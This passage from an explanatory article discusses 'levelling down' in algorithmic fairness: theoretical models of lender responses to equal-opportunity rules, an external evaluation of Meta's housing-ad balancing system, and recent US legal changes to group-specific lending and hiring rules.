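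Mittelstadt and colleagues blame the way researchers measure fairness. If the only measure is the gap between groups, a correction can target only that gap, and making one group worse off counts as progress if it narrows the gap. They call this "strict egalitarianism by default" because few researchers have argued for it. They think levelling down might sometimes be justified, but that the field lacks the measurement and reporting needed to justify it. They propose a framework based on harms instead.

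A lender can also respond to a rule by spending less on its predictions. Fu, Aseri and colleagues, in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, modelled a firm that chooses how much to invest in accuracy. They compared equal opportunity with equal treatment, which applies one threshold to everyone and ignores group membership. In their model, the algorithm is worse at telling good applicants from bad ones in the protected group. Equal opportunity therefore makes the firm reject safe applicants in the other group, accept risky ones in the protected group, or both. This lowers the return on a better algorithm, so the firm invests less and its predictions get worse. In a risky market, it then raises both thresholds, and the protected group gets fewer approvals than it would under equal treatment.

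This result is disappointing in the same way as the earlier one, but for a different reason, since here the protected group starts with the lower true-positive rate. It also contradicts the hope of Hardt and colleagues that the rule would push lenders to collect better data. The disagreement seems to depend on what the lender's money buys. Fu and colleagues assume that the lender chooses one level of effort for both groups, and that this effort always has less effect in the protected group. A lender that can buy data on the protected group alone has more reason to do so under equal opportunity, as the earlier calculation with a lender that ignored A's individual records showed. Both results are theoretical, and neither shows how real lenders would respond.

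The best field evidence of levelling down comes from advertising. In 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case over housing advertisements by agreeing to bring the mix of race and sex among the people who see each advertisement closer to the mix among those eligible to see it. This requirement resembles demographic parity more than equal opportunity. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) note that the settlement does not require total exposure to stay the same. It also counts views rather than people, so an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.

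They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one of each pair with Meta's balancing system and one without. The system did what the settlement required, and in all 18 tests on race it brought the imbalance from above 10 per cent to below it. But the advertisements run with the system reached 9.82 per cent fewer people on average and cost 12.02 per cent more per person reached. For a hair product that Meta would otherwise have shown mostly to Black users and women, both groups being compared saw less of the advertisement in four of six tests.

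The two versions in a pair went to separate audiences to stop them from bidding against each other, so some of the difference could come from competition with other advertisers. Still, Imana and colleagues tried an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost, which means at least some of the levelling down was avoidable.

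### Group-specific cut-offs in US law

Most of these rules need different cut-offs for different groups, which American law largely forbids. Fu and colleagues explain that using race or sex to set a threshold counts as disparate treatment, and that equal opportunity conflicts with Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly banned different cut-off scores by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin on employment tests. In lending, the main exception has been the special purpose credit program, which lets a lender offer credit to an underserved group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau amended the regulations on these programs in April 2026, in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, the new rule prohibits or restricts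 programs that target customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. It also ends liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for disparate impact, meaning neutral practices with unequal effects. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and a lawsuit in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn it, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed another on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Seven federal agencies had meanwhile withdrawn 2022 guidance that encouraged such programs, according to Volkova (2026), in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*. For hiring, an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules, but it left the statutes and court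 precedents unchanged.
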